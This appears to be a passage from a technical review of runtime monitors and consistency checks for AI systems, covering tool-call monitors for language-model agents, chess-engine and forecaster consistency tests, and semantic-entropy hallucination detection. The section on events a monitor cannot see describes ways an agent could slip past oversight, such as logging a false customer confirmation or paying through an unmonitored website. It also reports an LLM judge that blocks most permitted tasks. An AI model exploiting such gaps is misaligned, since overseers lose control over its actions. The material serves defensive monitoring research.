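A finite log can show that a rule of the form "nothing bad ever happens" has been broken, because no later event can undo the violation. It usually can't show that the rule will always hold, since something bad might still happen next. The payment rule is an exception, because it can no longer be broken once the customer confirms. The rule "the customer eventually confirms" is satisfied once a confirmation appears in the log, but a finite log can never show that it has been broken, because the customer might still confirm later.

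"Every request is eventually answered" is harder than either. As a formula, it is

*always* (request → *eventually* answer).

Take any finite log. It could continue in at least two ways:

- The system answers all outstanding requests and no more arrive, so the rule holds.
- A new request arrives and the system never answers it, so the rule fails.

Both continuations are possible after every finite log, so the monitor's verdict is always "not yet known", however long a customer has waited.

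Rules like this are not monitorable. Under a widely used definition by Pnueli and Zaks, which Ferrando and Cardoso adopt, a rule is monitorable if every finite log has some finite continuation that would establish whether the rule is satisfied or violated.

Meeting this definition doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch every violation. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, give the example "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". This rule is monitorable because a failure at any time would show that it was broken. But a system that runs forever without failing or succeeding also breaks the rule, and the monitor never reports it. Some stricter definitions require a monitor to catch every violation or to recognise every run that satisfies the rule. Aceto and colleagues treat monitorability as a scale, with more rules counting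 as monitorable as the required guarantees get weaker. Under the weakest guarantee, every rule is monitorable, because a monitor that never gives a verdict is never wrong.

Designers can often replace "eventually" with a deadline. A log that records the time of each event can show that the rule "every request is answered within 24 hours" was violated. The end of a session can also serve as a deadline. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a monitor that reminds an agent of any outstanding duties when a session is about to end. If the agent still doesn't carry them out, the monitor records a failure.

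### A simple monitor that overrides a complex controller

In a Simplex architecture, the monitor can hand control to a backup controller, which helps when nobody would have time to react to an alarm. The main controller normally runs the system and performs well, but it is too complex for anyone to prove that it is safe. The backup is much simpler and only has to keep the system out of danger. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still do that, so it must predict danger instead of waiting for a violation.

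The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in some fighter aircraft follows this pattern, with a human pilot as the complex controller. It repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a meeting between the system's testers and a trainee who had survived after losing consciousness in an F-16.

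The calculation doesn't use information about the mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early save in which the system pulled a pilot out of a steep attack on a ground target a split second before impact. It needed no information about what the target was or whether the attack would have succeeded. The system doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force has been developing a separate system for that.

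The engineers who designed Auto GCAS ranked avoiding unwanted activations above recovering the aircraft, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*. They did so because pilots had found earlier warning systems so annoying that they ignored them or switched them off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment, by which time a pilot in control would normally have pulled up.

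The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the total by late 2026 may be higher. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

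What counts as a save isn't always clear, because someone has to judge what the pilot would have done otherwise. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin and the Air Force disagree about three F-22 incidents. Lockheed Martin considers only one a definite save.

Unwanted activations are harder to count. The only available rate seems to come from an anecdote on the website Fighter Sweep, in which a test squadron pilot recalls three in 1,000 flight hours. The pilot also mentions one during a ground attack, which people attributed to rising terrain. At that rate, 4,000 hours would produce 12 unwanted activations, and the F-16 fleet has flown far more than that since 2014, so most activations would be false alarms. That may still be acceptable, because a pilot can cancel an unwanted activation with a switch,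 while a miss can be fatal.

Engineers have tried to reduce both kinds of error. According to Edwards Air Force Base, changes since 2010 include better path predictions and different altitude margins. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the US Navy will install the system on two more types of aircraft.

### Checking an agent's next action

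A language-model agent acts through tools, which are functions such as "look up an order" or "issue a refund". The model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software runs the call. A monitor between the model and the tools can therefore block an action before it takes effect.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built such a monitor, called Agent-C. One of its rules for a shop requires the agent to identify the customer before opening an order, and requires the order to belong to that customer. Agent-C works like this:

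1. The model proposes a tool call, such as opening order 8855.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who placed the order.
3. It adds the call to the log and translates the log and the rules into a logical formula.
4. A program called a solver tests whether any continuation of the log could still obey the rules.
5. If so, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again.

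Agent-C can use constrained decoding and rewrite only part of a call when the model's probabilities for each token are available. Otherwise, it has the model generate a new call.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a standard set of customer-service conversations in which another language model plays the customer. With Agent-C, every agent followed the rules in every task. This is what the design should produce, because the software runs only calls that the solver has accepted. The table shows how often the agents followed the rules without Agent-C, and how many tasks they completed within the rules with and without it:

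| Tasks and model | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules without Agent-C | Completed within the rules with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

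The monitor didn't reduce the amount of useful work on this measure. But the measure favours monitors, because it counts a task as a failure if the agent broke a rule to finish it. Agent-C also slowed the agents down. With Qwen3-32B, the average task took 480 seconds instead of 333.

ContrAgent gave similar results on another set of customer-service tasks, some of which the company's procedures permitted and some of which they didn't. Xiao and colleagues compared three ways of making an agent follow the procedures:

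| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Written instructions to the agent | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The second language model stopped almost every forbidden task but also most of the permitted ones. ContrAgent avoided this because Xiao and colleagues had turned each company's procedures into precise rules beforehand. They used a language model for much of this translation, so a person still has to check that each rule matches the procedure, just as someone has to check that a formal statement of a theorem matches the intended theorem.

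A monitor that blocks actions also has to track which actions actually took place. If it stops the agent from paying too early, no payment has been made, so the two-state monitor should go back to "waiting". If it stayed in "violated", it would refuse a legitimate payment after the customer had confirmed.

### General rules on recorded tool calls

Agent-C and ContrAgent used rules written for particular companies. In October 2026, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well five general rules would work without such tailoring. The rules require approval before an agent deletes something, switches off a protection, moves money, sends information out, or changes a device or setting. For deletion, the formula is

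*always*, for every object *a*, (delete(*a*) → *once* approved(*a*)).

The researchers didn't run any agents. They took existing records of tool calls from three public collections, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, sorted the calls into types by keywords in the tools' names, and replayed them through monitoring software. The AgentDojo results below are for GPT-4o, an older model:

| Records | Harmful runs flagged | Normal runs flagged |
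|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| STAC | 71.8% | no normal runs |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

A monitor that flags 29.3% of normal runs would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If one run in 100 were harmful, only about one alarm in 42 would come from a harmful run at the overall AgentDojo rates. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules could help choose runs for a person to review but shouldn't block actions automatically.

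The false alarms arose mainly because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the monitor flagged every action of a listed type, whatever had happened before it. A simple keyword search would have given the same results. Users had no opportunity to approve anything, because each gave one instruction and the agent then worked alone.

Approvals are common where the conversation allows them. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything. The general rules might therefore cause fewer false alarms there, but τ-bench has no labels showing which runs were harmful, so Kekatos and colleagues couldn't measure how many harmful runs the rules would catch.

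A more specific rule helped in banking by flagging a transfer only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the customer's account records. It raised false alarms in 6 of the 25 normal runs, compared with 11 for the general rule about money, but the detection rate also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. With so few normal runs, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but pooled records from many models showed the same pattern.

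The monitor missed 577 of the 1,931 harmful AgentDojo runs. In STAC it missed 136 of 483, because the last action, such as editing a spam filter or changing a calendar entry, didn't belong to any of the five types. Three other monitoring programs flagged the same STAC runs, so the misses came from the rules and the sorting of the calls, not from a software fault. The detection rate was lowest in R-Judge, because most of the harm there was in the content of a message, such as private information or unsafe advice, and a rule about the order of actions can't detect that.

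A correct alarm can come too late to be useful. In AgentDojo, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the harmful runs, and only at that call in another 17.7%. A monitor that can block calls could still act on an alarm raised at the final call, but a person reading the alarms probably couldn't.

### Events the monitor cannot see

The missing approvals in AgentDojo are an example of a general limit. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) proves that a monitor can always be right only if the rule gives the same verdict on any two histories that look the same to the monitor. Suppose the log records "confirm" and "pay" but not the flight numbers. A customer who confirms and pays for flight A then produces the same log as one who confirms flight A but is charged for flight B. The stricter payment rule allows the first sequence and forbids the second, but the monitor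 must either accept both and miss an error, or reject both and raise a false alarm.

Leaving out events that seem irrelevant can also change the monitor's verdict. Ferrando considers a rule that counts events, such as one that requires an approval within the last six events. If someone filters out routine events to save time, an old approval can appear recent enough.

The source of an event matters too. Ferrando points out that a model saying someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval. In the Agent-C experiments, the agent had a tool for recording that the customer had agreed. If it used this tool without asking the customer, the log would contain a false confirmation, and the monitor would allow the next step. A safer design would take the confirmation directly from the customer, for example through a button that the agent can't press.

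Blocking works only if every relevant action passes through the monitor. If the flight agent can also fill in a payment form on an airline's website, a monitor attached to its payment tool will miss that payment. Ferrando's proof that a monitor can prevent all violations also assumes that the software blocks an action when the monitor fails to respond, and that actions happen one at a time. If two payments went through at the same time, each could be within a spending limit while their total exceeded it.

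### Permitted sequences that do the wrong thing

With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke no rules but still failed 19.5% of the retail tasks and 56.5% of the airline tasks. The rules determined which actions the agent could take and when, but following them didn't ensure that the customer got what they wanted.

The flight agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the customer asks for a flight to Oslo on 3 May, but the agent offers one on 3 June. The customer confirms without noticing the error, and the agent pays. Even the stricter payment rule allows this, because the customer confirmed the flight the agent paid for. A rule that compared the two dates would catch the error, but only if its writer had anticipated this kind of mistake and the log recorded the date the customer asked for.

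An agent can also break a rule and still get the right result. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded customer-service conversations by Claude 3.7, an older model. In 97% to 99% of the successful ones, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the company's policy forbade. A monitor that stopped the agent each time would have interrupted nearly all of the successful conversations.

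An agent that did nothing would never break the payment rule. To catch it, the company would need a rule that requires action, such as "every customer who asks for a flight eventually gets a booking". The monitor could check this rule only at a deadline or at the end of the session, and the monitor would still accept the booking for 3 June.

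## Contradictory answers from chess engines and forecasting models

The best chess programs are much stronger than any person, so nobody can say whether one of them has evaluated a difficult position correctly. But anyone who knows the rules can see that a position without pawns or castling has the same value after the board is rotated. If a program gives the two versions very different evaluations, at least one is wrong.

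Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) generalized this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The checker needs a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between their true answers. In the chess example, P is "one position is a rotation of the other" and Q is "the evaluations are equal". If a model's answers to questions related by P violate Q, at least one answer is false, though the violation doesn't show which.

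The relation Q between a model's answers can also be an inequality. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model denied bail at first but no longer denied it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

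Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route between two places. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* equals the shortest distance from *y* to *x*, so a tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results. Similarly, a tester can shuffle a list and check that a program still returns the same median.

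A metamorphic test checks whether a program's answers to related questions fit a relation that correct answers must satisfy. Finding such a relation requires knowing the subject, but applying it takes only another run and a comparison. Blum and Kannan's program checkers also run a program on related questions, but they guarantee a detection rate, which a metamorphic test can't do because the program can make the same mistake on both questions.

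### Four rules for a chess engine

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program that plays better than any human. Leela evaluates a position on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). They used four rules:

- **Board symmetries:** rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling doesn't change its value.
- **Recommended moves:** playing the move that Leela considers best should hardly change the value.
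- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it doesn't change the value.
- **Swapped sides:** giving White's position to Black and Black's to White doesn't change the value for the player whose turn it is.

The positions for the first rule were artificial, and those for the other three came from a database of games. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have agreed differed by more than a given amount:

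| Rule | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

About 180 of the 200,000 artificial positions showed a difference of more than 0.5, which is half the distance between a draw and a certain win. The symmetry rule probably found the most contradictions partly because the researchers tried seven transformations of each position and recorded the largest difference. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move allowed White to force checkmate, and Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0% once it was played.

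Many of the small differences arise because an engine can examine only some of the possible continuations. When Fluri and colleagues let Leela search eight times as much, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes similar findings by two teams for Stockfish, another leading engine. The first team found deviations from every rule it tried, and the second reproduced them but found far fewer when Stockfish searched more deeply.

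A tester can find more contradictions by searching for them than by sampling positions at random. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that have produced the largest disagreements so far. Differences above 0.5 occurred in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of the positions from three runs of the genetic algorithm.

Language models do much worse on such tests. Hu and colleagues tested six models from 2025, most with step-by-step reasoning switched off, on 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Each model's two evaluations were within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6% of the pairs. The models often misread the rotated positions. In 818 answers, they refused to evaluate a rotated position on the false grounds that one side had more than one king.

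### Rules in ordinary language

Equivalence is harder to establish in ordinary language than in chess, where the checker knows exactly which positions are equivalent, and this causes false alarms. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests of three older language models using 36 rules, such as "if you paraphrase the input, the output should stay the same". The models broke the rules in 18% of tests on average. When the researchers examined 937 of these violations by hand, only about 62% were real errors. In some of the others, the rewriting had changed the meaning or the comparison software had failed to recognise that two answers were equivalent.

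Rerunning the tests doesn't separate real errors from false alarms. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that 21% of the real errors and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs.

### A guaranteed profit from inconsistent forecasts

Forecasts suit this kind of checking because nobody knows the right answers yet, but probability theory gives exact rules that forecasts should follow. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning and a 50% chance of not winning, and must buy and sell a ticket on each outcome at the matching price, 60 cents for winning and 50 cents for not winning. Each ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens.

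A trader sells the forecaster one ticket on each event and receives $0.60 + $0.50 = $1.10. Exactly one of the two events will happen, so the trader pays out $1 and keeps $0.10 whoever wins the election. If the two probabilities had added up to less than 1, the trader would have bought both tickets instead.

Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts allows no Dutch book if and only if some assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes fits every forecast. A computer that searches for the largest guaranteed profit will therefore find any contradiction in the set, even if it knows only how the events are logically related.

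In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a model put the probability that a share's return would fall in one range at 0.4000, in the next range at 0.3833, and in either of the two at 0.8167. The first two add up to 0.7833, so if bets were priced at these probabilities, a trader could buy the first two, sell the third and gain 0.0334 whatever the return.

To compare sets of different sizes, Andrews and Sarkar divide the profit by the number of tickets traded. This gives 0.011 for the share and 0.05 for the election. This number also measures how far the forecasts are from being consistent. Changing each election forecast by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, removes the contradiction, and changing both by less would not.

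### Whether inconsistent forecasters are less accurate

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether contradictions indicate how accurate a forecaster is. They collected questions from forecasting websites and news articles, all with known outcomes that the models couldn't have seen in training. A language model wrote logically related questions, and each forecaster answered every question separately. The forecasters used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

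The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation between the Brier score and the guaranteed profit on some of the ten checks. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

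| Check | Rule | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some of this correlation exists because better models tend to be better at everything. Paleka and colleagues found that errors on a general-knowledge exam correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks together were therefore somewhat more informative than an exam unrelated to forecasting, and the conditional check was much more informative. The negation check was unreliable, since forecasters that were more consistent on it did slightly worse on the news questions.

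Current models still contradict themselves. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 100 combinations of a share and a date. Each model received the share's daily returns for the previous 60 trading days and answered 14 separate questions about the next day. The average guaranteed profit per ticket ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

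The more consistent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a hundredfold difference in consistency corresponded to a difference of about 10% in accuracy. Some of the models may also have seen the actual share prices in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

How a checker asks the questions strongly affects how many contradictions it finds. Mentioning that "my phone battery is at 70%" made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less consistent. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one request, the contradictions almost disappeared. Asking each question separately exposes more contradictions, because a model that sees the questions together can make the numbers add up without knowing any more about the share.

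Simple checks may also reveal little about a recent model. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two such checks. One tests whether a model rates Bitcoin at least as likely to exceed $200,000 as to exceed $220,000. Andrews and Sarkar found more contradictions when their questions linked two shares or several days.

### Correcting a contradiction

A contradiction doesn't show which forecast to change. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one, so it can't be more likely. The smallest correction, measured by squared distance, changes both forecasts to 45%. If the 40% forecast was right, this correction makes it worse.

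The correction still reduces the total squared error over the two questions, whatever happens:

| Result | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate doesn't win by one point | 0.41 | 0.405 |
| The candidate wins by one to five points | 0.61 | 0.505 |
| The candidate wins by five points or more | 0.61 | 0.605 |

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that moving a set of inconsistent forecasts to the nearest consistent set always reduces the total squared error. But the guaranteed gain can be very small, and individual forecasts can get worse. In the last row, the forecast for a five-point win fell from 50% to 45% even though the event happened.

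Yuan and colleagues tried this correction on a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search for news. They generated several related questions for each of 1,587 real ones. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction and improved the Brier score on the real questions by 2.8%. They also trained a small language model to revise the forecasts using GPT-5.1's stated reasons for each one. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced contradictions by 82% to 90%, depending on the type of contradiction. Without the reasons, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%.

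### Consistent answers that are wrong

A forecaster that always gives 50% passes the negation check, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It also passes the and/or check, because its forecasts for A and B add up to 1, as do its forecasts for "A and B" and "A or B". It passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, although its forecasts contain no information about the world. It fails the conditional check, which requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of "A and B", because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and it gives 0.5. It would also fail on an election with three candidates, where its forecasts would add up to 150%.

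More checks can expose this forecaster, but no consistency check can expose one whose false beliefs are consistent with each other. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. If the forecaster answers every question accordingly, the forecasts fit a single assignment of probabilities, so de Finetti's theorem guarantees that no trader can make a sure profit from them. An engine that called every chess position a draw would also pass all four rules for Leela.

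Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. Hu and colleagues had Kimi K2 Turbo evaluate chess positions and their left-to-right reflections. Where it gave ordinary scores to both, the two evaluations differed by an average of 0.95 pawns. Its evaluations of the original positions differed from Stockfish's by an average of 3.96 pawns. Much of its error was therefore probably the same in both versions, so comparing the two couldn't reveal it.

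### Training a model to be consistent

Even if consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, training a forecaster to be consistent may not make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried a simpler method than training. They adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts using its answers to related questions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

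Yuan and colleagues' experiment separates the two effects more clearly. They rewarded their small model for accuracy, for consistency and for staying close to the original forecasts. Without the reward for consistency, the Brier score improved by 9.7% instead of 9.3%, a difference well within chance. Training for accuracy had already reduced the contradictions by roughly 40% to 50%, and the reward for consistency removed most of the rest without making the forecasts more accurate. A checker who counted contradictions would therefore have found far fewer, although the forecasts were no closer to the truth.

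Consistency can still be worth having in itself, because contradictory forecasts are hard to use in a decision. But training for it carelessly can make a model worse. Dragonevskiy trained a small model to answer factual questions and penalised it by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting on its answers. Contradictions between statements and their negations almost vanished, but in two of four runs the model's accuracy on simple reasoning questions fell to about the level of guessing. Some of the damaged models gave every statement a probability of 50%, while others gave confident, mutually consistent answers that bore little relation to the truth.

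Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for assigning wrong probabilities to statements already known to be true or false. Eight of ten runs now met the standard for stability, and the models answered 84.8% of factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for models trained without either penalty. The added penalty required known answers, which consistency checks are supposed to work without.

Training for accuracy doesn't remove every kind of contradiction either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model to forecast, then ran Paleka and colleagues' checks on it. Violations fell by 15% overall but rose by 46% on the negation check.

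Developers who want to keep consistency useful as a test could leave some checks out of the training. Fluri and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question reduced serious negation failures from 10.9% to 2.9%, while failures on paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training can still affect the checks left out, since Dragonevskiy's training also reduced contradictions of a kind it hadn't targeted. But testing a large set of linked forecasts for every possible contradiction is NP-complete, so training will usually cover only some checks, and a checker can use the others.

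## Repeating a question to a language model and comparing the answers

Asking a language model the same question several times is simpler than checking forecasts or chess positions for contradictions, which requires someone to work out how two different questions are related. Kalai and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates.

The answers can differ because a model draws each token at random. If the training text states a fact thousands of times, nearly all the probability goes to one answer. If a model has a 99% chance of answering "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, ten requests will all produce "Paris" about 90% of the time. For an obscure person's birthday, the probability is spread over many plausible dates. If it were spread evenly over 365 dates, at least two of ten answers would match only about 12% of the time.

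*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) offers one explanation of why comparing answers reveals errors: models' probabilities are fairly well calibrated. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the answers it has a 70% chance of giving are right 70% of the time, so the share of samples that agree with an answer estimates how likely that answer is to be right.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) applied the idea to longer texts. It has the model respond several more times to the same request, then measures how well the statements in the original response agree with the new responses. The paper tested five ways of measuring agreement, from comparing short sequences of words to asking a language model. The method found errors well in articles that GPT-3 wrote and people checked, and it needed no database of facts. But comparing words can mislead, because two sentences can share most of their words and contradict each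 other, or share few and mean the same thing.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed comparing meanings instead. They wanted to catch errors that are arbitrary, in the sense that they change with the random draw. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named a protein variant ending in C, which is correct, and sometimes one ending in D. Their method has three steps:

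1. Ask the model the question ten times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too.
3. Work out the share *p*(*c*) of the answers in each group *c*, and calculate the semantic entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*).

Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round, so they belong in different groups. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other when both answer the same question.

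Suppose ten answers about the year a bridge opened fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The semantic entropy is

*H* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 ≈ 1.03.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group with a share of 1, and the semantic entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30, which is the maximum for ten answers. The score applies to the question, so it can't show which group is right, or whether any is.

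This version is for cases where users can see only the model's text. The standard version also uses the probability of each answer, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

The checker must be able to tell whether two answers mean the same thing, but it doesn't need to know the correct answer. It can group the answers about sotorasib without knowing what the drug does, as long as it notices that C and D are different. Farquhar and colleagues tried a small model trained to recognise entailment, but chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with people's.

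Grouping does take some general knowledge. A checker that treats thiamine and vitamin B1 as different substances will count them as two answers and may raise a false alarm. Grouping also requires deciding how much detail matters. In one of the paper's examples, the question was when a television company launched its digital service. Some answers gave the year and others the exact date, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

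### Results on older and newer models

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. They used 400 test questions from each set and withheld any accompanying passages, because the models made too few errors when given them. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning averaged 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true averaged 0.698.

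The researchers also tested the method on biographies of 21 little-known people that GPT-4 had written. Software split the text into 150 factual claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the software compared the new answers with the original claim. This again detected errors better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

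Newer models have given much weaker results. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models on seven sets of questions and documents. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62, little better than guessing. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of the questions that a model got wrong had sampled answers that all fell into one group, so their semantic entropy was zero.

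Some of this decline may come from the method. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity instead of by entailment. The answers 15 December 2021 and 15 December 2022 are very similar, so the software could easily group them together and hide the disagreement. The researchers also gave the models the passages for some questions, so the remaining errors differ from those a model makes when answering from memory.

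The probabilities of individual tokens can help catch some errors that grouping the answers misses. On finance and law questions, a score based on these probabilities raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 from 0.51 to 0.72. The score uses the same ten answers, but it can be computed only if the company that runs the model makes the probabilities available.

The second stage of training, which makes models more helpful, may also make their answers more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) drew ten answers to each of 790 questions and found that for 40% of the questions, all ten fell into one group. On those questions every answer gets the same score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Drawing tokens more randomly hardly helped. With Qwen3-14B, the answers fell into one group for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the version trained only through the first stage.

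The effect depends on how developers train the model, since the figure was 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. Liu also tried grouping answers by entailment on 200 questions and got an AUROC of about 0.51, so the similarity measure can't fully explain the weaker results.

However, Liu's questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed around popular misconceptions, which are especially hard for this kind of check to catch. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on TruthfulQA persisted when the prompt was reworded. On Med-HALT, a medical test, far more of the errors looked like random guesses. Repeating a question is therefore more likely to expose a guess about an obscure fact than a popular misconception.

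### Wrong answers that never change

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that repeating a question fails to reveal. They recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise.

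They counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so the check becomes less useful as models improve. For example, if a small model makes 200 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors, repetition could expose up to 80% of its errors. If a large model makes 50 of each, repetition could expose at most 50%.

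Tan and colleagues then compared several detectors on two sets of answers, one containing only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent ones. Each set also contained correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
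| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Program that reads the model's internal state | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The fall to 0.46 follows largely from the definition. An error counts as self-consistent only if 16 answers agree, so ten more answers will usually agree too, and the semantic entropy will be near zero. Correct answers aren't selected for agreement, and some of them vary, so semantic entropy tends to rate them as slightly more suspect than self-consistent errors. The drop for the other three detectors is more informative because they don't compare repeated answers. It suggests that self-consistent errors also look more like correct answers in the model's probabilities and internal state.

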